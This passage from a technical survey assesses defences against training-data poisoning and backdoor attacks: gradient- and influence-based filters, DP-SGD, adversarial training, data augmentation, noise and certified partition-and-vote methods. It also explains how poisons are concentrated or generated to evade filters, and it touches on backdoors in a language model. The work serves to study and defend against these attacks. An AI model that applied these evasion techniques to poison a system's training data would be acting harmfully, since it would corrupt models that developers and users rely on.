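EPIC chooses representative images to minimise the total distance from each image's gradient to that of its nearest representative. An isolated image adds a lot to this total unless it is itself a representative, so EPIC tends to select it. Every few passes, EPIC assigns each image to its nearest representative and drops the representatives with no other image assigned to them. To save time, it uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer, so a full run took 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes for undefended training.

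With EPIC's representatives set at 10% of the data, gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time instead of 45%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.5%. At 30%, the attack succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 87.05%. In transfer learning, bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 86% to 1% and accuracy rose slightly. The filter can therefore work even when most poisons are effective. It did less well against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching. The backdoor still worked on 11.55% of triggered images, down from 78.54%, and accuracy fell by six points.

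An attacker could evade EPIC by making effective poisons whose gradients stay close to one another, since none would then be isolated. Yang and colleagues think this would need too much computation and might weaken the attack. They add that starting from similar-looking images does not produce such clusters, but leave open whether a more careful choice of images would. They did not build an attack against their own filter, so the low success rates apply only to attacks that were not designed to evade it.

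### Working back from a suspicious prediction

A defender who knew the target could look directly for training examples whose gradients pull the model towards the wrong answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, do this for any prediction that the defender suspects. During training, the defender saves the parameters at several checkpoints. The influence of training example i on the suspect prediction is then

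GAS_i = Σ_c (η_c / b) · (g_i,c · g_s,c) / (‖g_i,c‖ ‖g_s,c‖)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c, η_c is the step size and b is the batch size. The vector g_i,c is the gradient of the training example's loss, and g_s,c is the gradient of the suspect's loss under the label that the finished model gave it. If the suspect is the target, g_s,c is the gradient that a gradient-matching attacker tries to imitate.

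Earlier influence measures did not divide by the gradients' lengths, and so missed many poisons. Networks learn poisons quickly, after which the poisons' loss and gradients are tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed the effect by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "aeroplane", to 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. These zeros taught the network to call other zeros aeroplanes, yet none of the earlier measures consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples. With the division, the added zeros took all five places.

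This measure can also help to find which prediction was targeted. The influences of the training examples on an ordinary prediction form roughly a bell curve, but for a targeted prediction the poisons form an extra clump at the high end. The defender ranks the predictions by how far their most influential examples stand out, removes those examples for the top-ranked prediction, retrains, and repeats until the prediction changes.

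Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on backdoor and triggerless attacks in speech, images and text:

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: a burst of noise in recordings of spoken digits | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 points |
| Backdoor: altered pixels or added noise in CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Triggerless: reworded film reviews | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
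| Triggerless: convex polytope on CIFAR-10 | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The attack always failed on the analysed target, but this was guaranteed because the procedure continues until the prediction changes. The effect on other triggered inputs is more informative. Cleaning based on a single target reduced the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. The method also discards far less clean data than Deep k-NN and needs no verified images.

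Its main drawback is that someone has to choose which predictions to examine. A triggerless attack may concern one input among millions, and if that input isn't examined, the poisons stay. If the model is already in use, the harm may come before the investigation. The ranking is also relative, so some prediction ranks first even when there has been no attack, and an analyst must judge whether it is wrong. Each examination compares the suspect input with every training example at every checkpoint, and each round of removal requires retraining. For large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest ranking roughly with a single checkpoint, then doing the full calculation for perhaps the top tenth.

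Hammoudeh and Lowd name three situations in which the method may fail: the attacker needs only a few poisons, the poisons make up so much of the data (say, 10%) that they no longer stand out, or they are no more influential than clean examples. To test the third, they rebuilt the convex polytope attack so that it also minimised an estimate of the influence score. The target's average rank slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. This is better evidence than most filters have, but the attack used a rough estimate on four checkpoints, because Hammoudeh and Lowd considered the exact gradient of the score intractable. Engstrom and colleagues have since developed an exact method for differentiating through training, which might allow a stronger attack.

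### Poisons built to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks against five common filters. The filters discarded examples that were far from the centre of their class, far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main directions of variation in the data, or poorly fitted by the model. The poisons they took from earlier work all failed against such filters, but nobody had designed those poisons to evade them.

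The attacks by Koh and colleagues combine two ideas. The first is to concentrate the poisoned examples in a few places. An example far from all the clean data still has close neighbours if the attacker puts other poisoned examples beside it, and the model is more likely to fit a group than a single point. For common two-class linear models, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one per class, can do as much damage as any larger number, provided that the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex. The second idea is to include the filters as constraints in the attacker's optimisation. In the fastest version, the attacker first picks "decoy" parameters that make many mistakes on test data, then looks for points that satisfy the constraints and would lead training to those parameters.

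Poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, even after the defender discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class. The same poisons worked against each of the five anomaly filters. They did much less damage against the filter that discards poorly fitted examples when the attacker had wrongly guessed the defender's loss function or training procedure.

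These were indiscriminate attacks, and the models were linear. Two of the three attack algorithms make no assumption about the test data, so an attacker could aim them at a single target without modification. The third works only for indiscriminate attacks. Koh and colleagues did not test targeted versions, and they leave open whether any of the attacks would work on neural networks, where the result of training depends on the random initialisation. Their proof about two points does not cover neural networks. The poisons are also not clean-label, so a person might notice the wrong labels. An attacker limited to correct labels and faint changes would have fewer ways to get past the filters. On the other hand, a targeted attacker has to change only one prediction, which takes less control over the training set.

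Bunching poisons together can also help an attacker against other defences. Four poisons defeat Deep k-NN at k = 5 this way, and an attacker would need to do the same in gradient space to defeat EPIC. Activation clustering looks for tight bunches in feature space, so it might catch poisons that another filter misses. Combining filters may not be enough, though, since Koh and colleagues' poisons satisfied five different filtering rules at once. They doubt that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem, because for many kinds of data an attacker could still choose plausible examples that all push the trained model in the same direction, even if the defender knew exactly what clean examples look like.

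## Can training be made less sensitive to poisoned examples?

A defender who can't reliably identify the poisoned examples can keep every example and change the training procedure instead. The aim is to stop a small group of examples from determining any one prediction.

### Limiting each example's gradient

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for something that all poisoning attacks have in common. In their measurements, poisons had longer gradients than clean examples, and the two pointed in different directions. A defence that reduced both differences, which they call gradient shaping, would not have to recognise the attack. To test the idea, they borrowed differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any single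 training example. It changes each example's gradient g in two steps:

g′ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

g″ = g′ + N(0, σ²I)

The first step, clipping, shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The second adds a random number to every entry, and σ sets the typical size of these numbers.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and a batch contains nine clean examples with gradient (−1, 0) and one poison with gradient (6, 8). The poison's gradient has length 10, and the batch average is (−0.3, 0.8), to which the poison contributes more than the nine clean examples combined. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of C = 1 shrinks the poison's to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the clean ones unchanged. The average becomes (−0.84, 0.08), close to the clean gradient. But if five of the ten examples were poisons, the average after clipping would be (−0.2, 0.4), so the poisons would again pull it far from the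 clean gradient. Noise is added to disrupt this combined effect of poisons whose gradients point the same way.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They first tested a single feature-collision poison, which the attacker added when the developer retrained an existing model. On a small CIFAR-10 network, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its original accuracy. Clipping combined with noise gave the same success rate, and the network lost only 15% of its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, one combination stopped the attack completely, and the network lost less than 10% of its accuracy.

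Attacks with several poisons were much harder to stop. In tests on shopping records, clipping alone left the attack's success rate above 94%, although the attacker needed an average of 5.43 poisons instead of 1.08. Adding enough noise to lower the success rate to 7% also removed three quarters of the model's accuracy. Gradients shrink as a model learns, but DP-SGD keeps adding noise of the same size, which eventually outweighs the gradients from clean examples too.

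Clipping also more than halved the damage from randomly flipped labels, an indiscriminate attack. It failed against a stronger attack whose 4,320 poisons were copies of just three images, and at one setting it made the damage slightly worse. These poisons resemble the concentrated ones that Koh and colleagues used to get past filters.

DP-SGD has done poorly against newer targeted attacks. When Geiping and colleagues tried it against bullseye polytope in transfer learning, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91.97% to 69.78%. But they clipped the gradient of the whole batch, which does not limit how much a single poisoned example contributes to it, so they did not test the procedure in the example above.

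DP-SGD now runs on much larger models. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) used it to fine-tune a language model with three billion parameters. This weakened a text backdoor when there were few poisons, while lowering accuracy by less than eight points. DP-SGD can also support formal guarantees, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) computes for small image datasets.

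### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training is a well-known defence against attackers who alter the inputs to a finished model. The developer alters training images so that they fool the network in its current state, then trains it to label them correctly. Geiping and colleagues adapted this to poisoning. For each batch of 128 images, their training program carries out these steps:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons (about 96 images at their strongest setting) and stand-in targets (about 32).
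2. Take the most common label among the stand-in poisons as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Run five steps of gradient matching to alter the stand-in poisons, within a fixed perturbation budget, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Put the two parts back together with their true labels and update the network.

The network therefore trains on a fresh attack in every batch, along with the correct labels for the images under attack. The defender uses only five steps, where a real attacker might use 250, but can work on the actual network while the attacker has only a surrogate. After this training, real poisons tended not to change how the network classified the target. If the attacker moved a frog picture next to a target aeroplane in feature space, the network classified the frog picture as an aeroplane, as if it had been mislabelled, and still classified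 the target correctly.

The gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of trials against undefended networks trained from scratch. It succeeded in none of 20 trials against defended networks, even though the attacker had trained the surrogate with the same defence. The defence reduced clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. It still gave some protection when the attacker had far more poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded more often as their number grew.

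The defence was less attractive in transfer learning. Against bullseye polytope, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% when three quarters of each batch served as stand-in poisons, but only to 90% when one quarter did. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both stopped the same attack completely and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Geiping and colleagues gave the filters that needed it the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. Even so, a filter may be the better choice when an attack gathers its poisons around a target.

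The defender has to pick an attack to simulate, so it matters whether the protection extends to others. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training only against gradient matching, then using different attacks:

| Real attack | Setting | Success without defence | Success after training against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | Retraining all layers | 80% | 8.33% |
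| Bullseye polytope | Retraining the last layer | 100% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Retraining the last layer | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Retraining the last layer | 55.59% | 3.32% |

The defence also protected against every other attack in the table. Against the hidden-trigger backdoor, it worked better than simulating that backdoor, which still let the attack succeed 24.78% of the time. But all these attacks make small changes across a whole image, so they are more alike than you might expect from their names.

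The results were different for backdoors that use a visible patch. The attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images, and the defender trained with random patches of noise. This cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 30% when the trigger was a noisy checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% when it was a small Firefox logo. When the defender instead pasted in pieces of other training images, the success rate fell to about 26% for both triggers. Surprisingly, optimising each simulated patch to do the most harm gave almost no protection, perhaps because the optimisation was poor. The defence could therefore reduce the success of a trigger it had never seen, but only if the simulated patches were varied in the right way.

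### Mixing images together

Pasting pieces of one training image into another is an existing technique called CutMix, which developers use to improve accuracy. It is a form of data augmentation, meaning random changes to training images that help a network to generalise. Mixup, a related technique, blends two whole images and their labels:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.5, mixup averages a frog image and an aeroplane image and labels the result half frog, half aeroplane. If the frog was a poison and the attacker had changed a pixel by 16, the blend contains a change of only 8, on top of an unrelated picture that the attacker did not plan for. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason mixup should help. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions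 gradually between one image and the next, which leaves less room for a small pocket of wrong predictions around the target.

They tested several augmentations and DP-SGD against gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set. MaxUp, in the table below, makes four versions of each image with random squares blacked out and trains on the version with the highest loss. The adaptive attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation as the defender or, for DP-SGD, accounted for the noise when making the poisons.

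| Training method | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

Only the weaker defences fit the paper's title, which claims protection without an accuracy trade-off. Four-image mixup and MaxUp lost 4.6 and 6.0 points of accuracy. The adaptive attack, which needed no new method, raised the success rate against four-image mixup from 5% to 55%. MaxUp resisted it best. CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attack than the ordinary one, but with 20 runs per figure this could easily be chance.

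CutMix worked much better than mixup against visible patches. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put a patch on 10% of the images in one class. The backdoor worked 45.6% of the time without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7% with CutMix, which also raised accuracy slightly. When every image in the class carried the patch, mixup did not help, while CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup blends images, which makes the patch fainter but leaves it whole. CutMix often cuts the patch up or covers it, so the network also has to learn the class from images without it.

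In the same experiments, mixup and CutMix each reduced the success of feature collision from 80% to 5%. They were less effective against convex polytope, whose success fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix, probably because poisons that surround a target can move a little and still surround it. On ImageNet, mixing four images cut the success of gradient matching from 90% to 30%, though in only ten trials.

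### Noise that the network can ignore

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) starts from the observation that a strong poison's gradient matches the target's only at particular pixel values, so a small further change can destroy the match. Clean images don't depend on such precise values, so they should tolerate the same change.

Their defence first trains the network for five passes through the data, before the attack has taken hold. For each image x_i it then searches for the largest change that leaves the network's answer nearly the same:

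ε_i = argmin over ε of D(f(x_i + ε), f(x_i)) − λ‖ε‖

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a larger change. No pixel may change by more than 16 out of 255. This "friendly" noise mostly falls on parts of the image to which the network is least sensitive, and it stays fixed for the rest of training. The program also adds new random noise on every pass to disturb poisons in the more sensitive parts.

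Against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, combining friendly noise with random noise cut the attack's success rate from 75% to zero and lowered accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. In the same comparison, the method of Geiping and colleagues also stopped every attack and kept 91.29% accuracy, but training took four and a half hours instead of 37 minutes. The friendly noise may not be essential, because random noise alone, drawn uniformly from −32/255 to 32/255, also stopped every attack and kept 91.61% accuracy. Two other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about four points when used alone, so adding friendly noise helped in those cases.

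Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack based on gradient matching, still worked on 21.52% of triggered images, down from 83.48%. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker simulate the noise while making the poisons, success rose to about 31%, a change within the margin of error. They argue that an adaptive attack is impractical because the noise can take a vast number of forms, but an attacker only needs poisons that work often enough. In *Witches' Brew*, gradient matching regained most of its success against random crops and flips once the attacker simulated them.

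Noise worked much less well in transfer learning. With friendly noise, bullseye polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and feature collision 30%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. Geiping and colleagues found that random noise alone reduced bullseye polytope's success rate only from 100% to 90%. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* showed that most of the poisons contribute to the attack in transfer learning. This may be one reason noise works less well there, since it has to spoil far more of them than in training from scratch.

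### Stronger poisons from a diffusion model

All these defences were tested against attacks that start with ordinary training images and alter them. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, instead generated better starting images with a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. At each step they steered the picture towards the intended class and, more weakly, towards a gradient that would help the attack. They then ran gradient matching on the finished pictures and kept the most effective ones. People shown the generated pictures, before the final alterations, named the intended class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images.

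With only 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the usual number, this attack succeeded 70% of the time, while ordinary gradient matching managed 20%. With 25 poisons, the figures were 30% and zero. Souri and colleagues then tested the 50-poison attack, and a backdoor made in the same way, against defences that included these:

| Defence | Triggerless attack: success | Triggerless attack: clean accuracy | Backdoor: success | Backdoor: clean accuracy |
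|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 92.16% | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| DP-SGD | 50% | 91.34% | 27.65% | 91.47% |
| Mixup | 40% | 91.39% | 24.40% | 91.66% |
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 90.24% | 16.21% | 90.13% |

They conclude that their attacks breach these defences, which is fair for the triggerless attack because no defence brought its success rate below 40%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so chance alone could explain even the fall from seven successes to four. For the backdoor, mixup roughly halved the success rate and spectral signatures cut it by two thirds, but a trigger that works one time in six would still be useful to an attacker.

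The results also depend on the defences' settings. Souri and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy high, and they acknowledge that stronger ones could suppress the attacks but would reduce accuracy much more. Their DP-SGD lost less than a point of accuracy, about as little as the milder version that Borgnia and colleagues tested, which also did little to stop ordinary gradient matching. Mixup reduced the attacks' success by a little under half in Souri and colleagues' tests and by exactly half in the earlier ones. The new poisons may therefore survive mixup no better than the old ones, and their advantage is that an attacker needs far fewer of them.

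The experiments did not include MaxUp, friendly noise or training on simulated poisons, which had the best earlier results. Of the three, training on simulated poisons has the clearest rationale, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the starting images. But the simulated poisons are made by altering ordinary training images. If the attacker starts from a generated image, it may already be close to an effective poison before the attacker uses any of the perturbation budget the defender planned for.

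## What protection can be proved?

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could overturn them. Some defences instead provide a certificate, a proof that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker made at most r changes to the training data. The defender calculates r separately for each input.

The proof covers attacks not yet invented, because it depends only on how many changes the attacker made. It holds however the altered images look, whether or not their labels are correct, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

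The defender has to calculate r from a dataset that may already contain poisons. The guarantee still holds because if at most r changes separate the poisoned dataset from the clean one, training on either gives the same prediction. If r = 20, then either clean data would have led to the same prediction, or the attacker made more than 20 changes. The prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too. Researchers therefore report the certified fraction, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which r is at least some stated number.

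The same proof can cover a backdoor if the defender calculates r for the input with the trigger on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first certificates for deep networks against an attacker who can add, remove or alter any training examples. Their method (DPA) has three steps:

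1. Add up the pixel values of each training image, divide the sum by k, and use the remainder to assign the image to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Have all k networks classify each new input, and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class with the smaller number in the dataset's list of classes.

The part an image is assigned to depends only on the image itself, so adding or removing one image never moves another. Each addition or removal therefore affects one part, one network and at most one vote. This holds only if the same part always produces the same network, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed. The networks must also share nothing that depends on the full dataset. Levine and Feizi started from code that rescaled images using averages from the whole training set. This would have let a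 single poison influence every network, so they calculated the averages separately for each part.

The size of the certificate follows from the vote count. Suppose that 250 networks classify a picture of an aeroplane, and that 160 vote for "aeroplane", 60 for "frog" and 30 for other classes. The most an attacker can do with one change is to turn an aeroplane vote into a frog vote, which narrows the gap of 100 votes by two. After 50 changes, the vote is tied at 110 each. Aeroplanes are class 0 in CIFAR-10 and frogs are class 6, so "aeroplane" wins the tie and r = 50. If the picture showed a frog and the votes were the other way round, the tie would go against it and r would be 49. In general, if n_a networks vote for the winning class a and n_b for another class b, then

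r = min over b ≠ a of ⌊(n_a − n_b − 1{b < a}) / 2⌋

The last term is 1 if class b would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Each change is the addition or removal of one image. Altering an image counts as two changes, since the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another. The aeroplane's certificate therefore covers 50 inserted poisons but only 25 altered images, and the frog's covers 24. Clean-label attacks usually alter existing images, so the smaller figures apply to them.

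Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The last column below gives the number of changes against which at least half the test images are certified to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Networks (k) | Images per network | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
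| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

The certificate can never exceed k/2, even if every network agrees, so large certificates require many networks, which leaves fewer training images for each. Fifty examples are enough to learn digits but not CIFAR-10 pictures, where accuracy drops to 70% even with only 50 networks. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks in the previous sections scored 92 to 95%, although they used a different architecture.

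### Larger certificates from the same data

DPA assumes that every poison takes a vote away from the winning class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a way to avoid this worst case. The method cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to d networks, and trains d times as many networks in total. Each network still trains on 1/k of the data, and each poison still reaches 1/k of the networks.

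Suppose d = 4 and a poison reaches four networks, of which three vote for "aeroplane" and one already votes for "frog". The poison can switch only three votes to "frog", which narrows the gap by six, whereas the DPA calculation would have allowed for eight. The defender can look up how the networks using each piece voted, and so can calculate a larger r. Clean accuracy hardly changes, but training takes d times as long.

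*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes. After the first vote, the two leading classes enter a second round, where every network chooses whichever of the two it scored higher. In the aeroplane example, if 20 of the 30 other networks prefer "aeroplane" to "frog", the vote becomes 180 to 70 and the attacker needs to turn 55 votes to force a tie. The attacker could also try to eliminate "aeroplane" in the first round or bring a different class into the second, so the certificate is based on whichever route needs the least poisoning. The run-off needs no extra training, but clean accuracy falls slightly because networks that are bad at recognising a given image also vote on it.

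Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several networks on each part and averaging their scores before the vote. The table gives the certified fractions on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and the amount of training relative to DPA.

| Method | Training cost | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
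| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| 16 networks per part with run-off | 16 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| 32 networks per part with run-off | 32 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

Most of these gains are small for the computing time they take. The exception is the bottom row, which is the source of the 27-point improvement in Rezaei and colleagues' abstract. The run-off accounts for at most 3.7 of those points, so most of the gain must come from averaging 32 networks. But going from 16 networks to 32 made almost no difference on traffic signs (49.33% and 49.61% at 22 changes), so the 20-point jump on CIFAR-10 looks odd. The row with 16 networks is probably a safer guide.

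### How many poisons could any defence tolerate?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every defence. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples before it is likely to classify a given input correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, an attacker can reduce any defence to guessing on that input with an average number of changes of at most

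c · N/n

where c is a constant that does not depend on N or n. If the attacker poisons about N/n examples, then a random sample of n examples contains about one poison on average, so no sample large enough to learn from is likely to be clean.

The conjecture has been proved for three simplified problems. In the first, each of m possible inputs has its own unrelated label, so the only way to know an input's label is to have seen it. That takes about m random examples, so n is about m. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of the target, and an attacker who relabels all of them removes the correct label from the training set. The other two problems are matching m known clusters to m class names, and separating classes whose examples form round clouds of equal width. The limit is still unproved for ordinary images.

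If it is true, partition-and-vote is already close to the best possible defence. With n examples in each part there are N/n networks, and if the winning class leads by a share Δ of the votes, the certificate is about

r ≈ (Δ/2) · N/n

which differs from the limit only by a constant. Stronger defences would then have to come from learning methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving DPA better data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the networks became as accurate with half the data, which allowed twice as many parts and roughly doubled the number of changes tolerated at the same accuracy. On traffic signs the number more than tripled.

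Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbour defence that tolerated many more poisons than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images using hand-designed edge features, so it needed less data than a network starting from raw pixels. When they built the same features into the models that vote in DPA, the two defences performed about equally well.

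The conjecture concerns an attacker who can insert and remove any examples, with any labels. A clean-label attacker has fewer options, so a defence that exploited those restrictions might tolerate more poisons. The limit also applies to one chosen input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this limit overestimates indiscriminate attacks, because the poisons that change one prediction may not affect another.

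### The learning theory of targeted poisoning

A class of models is learnable if collecting enough examples can make the error as small as desired, provided that some model in the class labels everything correctly. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) considered an attacker who sees the training set and the target, then replaces b of the m training examples. They proved that every learnable class remains learnable, with certificates, as long as b grows more slowly than m.

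One of their proofs is short. Train on a random sample of √(m/b) examples and ignore the rest. The chance that the sample contains a poison is at most

√(m/b) · b/m = √(b/m)

With 100 poisons in a million examples, a random sample of 100 examples has at most a 1% chance of containing a poison. If the number of poisons stays the same, a larger dataset allows a larger sample and a lower chance. This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample, so for the stronger result Gao and colleagues train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, as DPA does. They also proved that robust learning is impossible for some simple hypothesis classes if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however large the dataset.

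Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculated the lowest possible error in that case. Let η be the share of the training set that the attacker can replace. The complexity of a class of models is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines dividing a plane in two, d = 3. The error that matters here is the probability that a random input is vulnerable, meaning that some permitted set of replacements would make the model mislabel it:

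error = Pr[there is an S′ within ηn replacements of S such that the model trained on S′ mislabels x]

S is the clean training set of n examples and x is the random input. Their main theorem is that the best achievable error is proportional to ηd:

min(c₂ηd, 1/100) ≤ lowest possible error ≤ c₁ηd

The constants c₁ and c₂ are the same for all classes of models. The upper bound holds for any data that some model in the class fits perfectly, and the lower bound for the hardest such data. So doubling either the attacker's share or the complexity of the model doubles the share of inputs the attacker could flip.

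The method that achieves the upper bound splits the data into 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote, so the attacker can corrupt at most one part in seven. It also provides certificates based on the vote margin. But the theory is far from practice. In a standard CIFAR-10 attack with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, η = 1%, so the method would train 3,500 networks on about 14 images each. The theorem also gives no useful bound for such networks, because their VC dimension d is typically larger than the number of training images, which makes ηd greater than 1 even for a single poison.

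The problem is harder when no model fits the data perfectly. Suppose that identical inputs carry the label "yes" 51% of the time. An attacker who replaces slightly more than 1% of the examples can reverse the majority whenever doing so would make the prediction for the target wrong, so a method that always follows the majority can be wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every method without randomness has this weakness. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a method that chooses its model partly at random can keep the additional error caused by the attacker to about √(dη), and that no method can do substantially better. This guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. If dη is 0.0001, the additional error is of the order of 1%, compared with 0.01% for data that some model fits perfectly.

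### Guarantees from differential privacy

Chornomaz and colleagues took their way of choosing a model from differential privacy. In the basic definition, a training method has privacy level ε if, for any two datasets T and T′ that differ in one example and any set A of possible models,

Pr[training on T gives a model in A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on T′ gives a model in A]

To apply this to poisoning, let A be the models that give the target the attacker's label. If clean training produces such a model with probability p, then one changed example can raise that probability to at most e^ε · p. Applying the rule r times gives a limit for r changed examples:

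attack success rate ≤ e^(rε) · p

Suppose that p = 0.1% and ε = 0.1. Ten changed examples can raise the success rate to at most 0.27%, and 50 can raise it to at most 15%. With 70, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection. With the looser setting ε = 1, this happens with seven changed examples.

Like DPA, this guarantee covers unknown attacks, and it applies to a single network. But it limits only the probability of success over the random choices made in training, so an attack could still succeed against a particular trained model. DP-SGD, the usual way to train a private network, satisfies a slightly weaker definition that allows a small extra probability of failure. A smaller ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy.

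### Certifying ordinary training exactly

DPA replaces the developer's model with a vote among many models, and differential privacy adds noise to training. A few researchers have tried to certify ordinary, unmodified training instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range for each parameter at each step of training, and the parameter must stay within that range whatever the attacker does within the budget. The ranges are wider than necessary and can grow until they exclude nothing. The method then certifies nothing, even if the model is safe.

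Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues removed this looseness for very small models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026). They write poisoning, training and prediction as one optimisation problem. A variable for each training example is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the attacker's budget. Further equations describe every training step and the finished model's predictions. A general-purpose solver then searches for the changes that do the most damage. It tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

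Sosnin and colleagues tested their exact method only on a single linear layer, with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten features. On a synthetic two-class problem with 100 training examples, the solver could prove which attack was worst within its one-hour limit only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. The certificate also holds only for one random starting point and one order of the training data. The experiments measured general damage to the model, though Sosnin and colleagues describe how to adapt the equations to targeted and backdoor attacks. On the same problems, earlier range-based methods certified 0% accuracy. The exact method is useful for studying what optimal poisons look like and where looser methods lose precision, but it is very far from certifying an image classifier.

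### Are the certified budgets large enough to matter?

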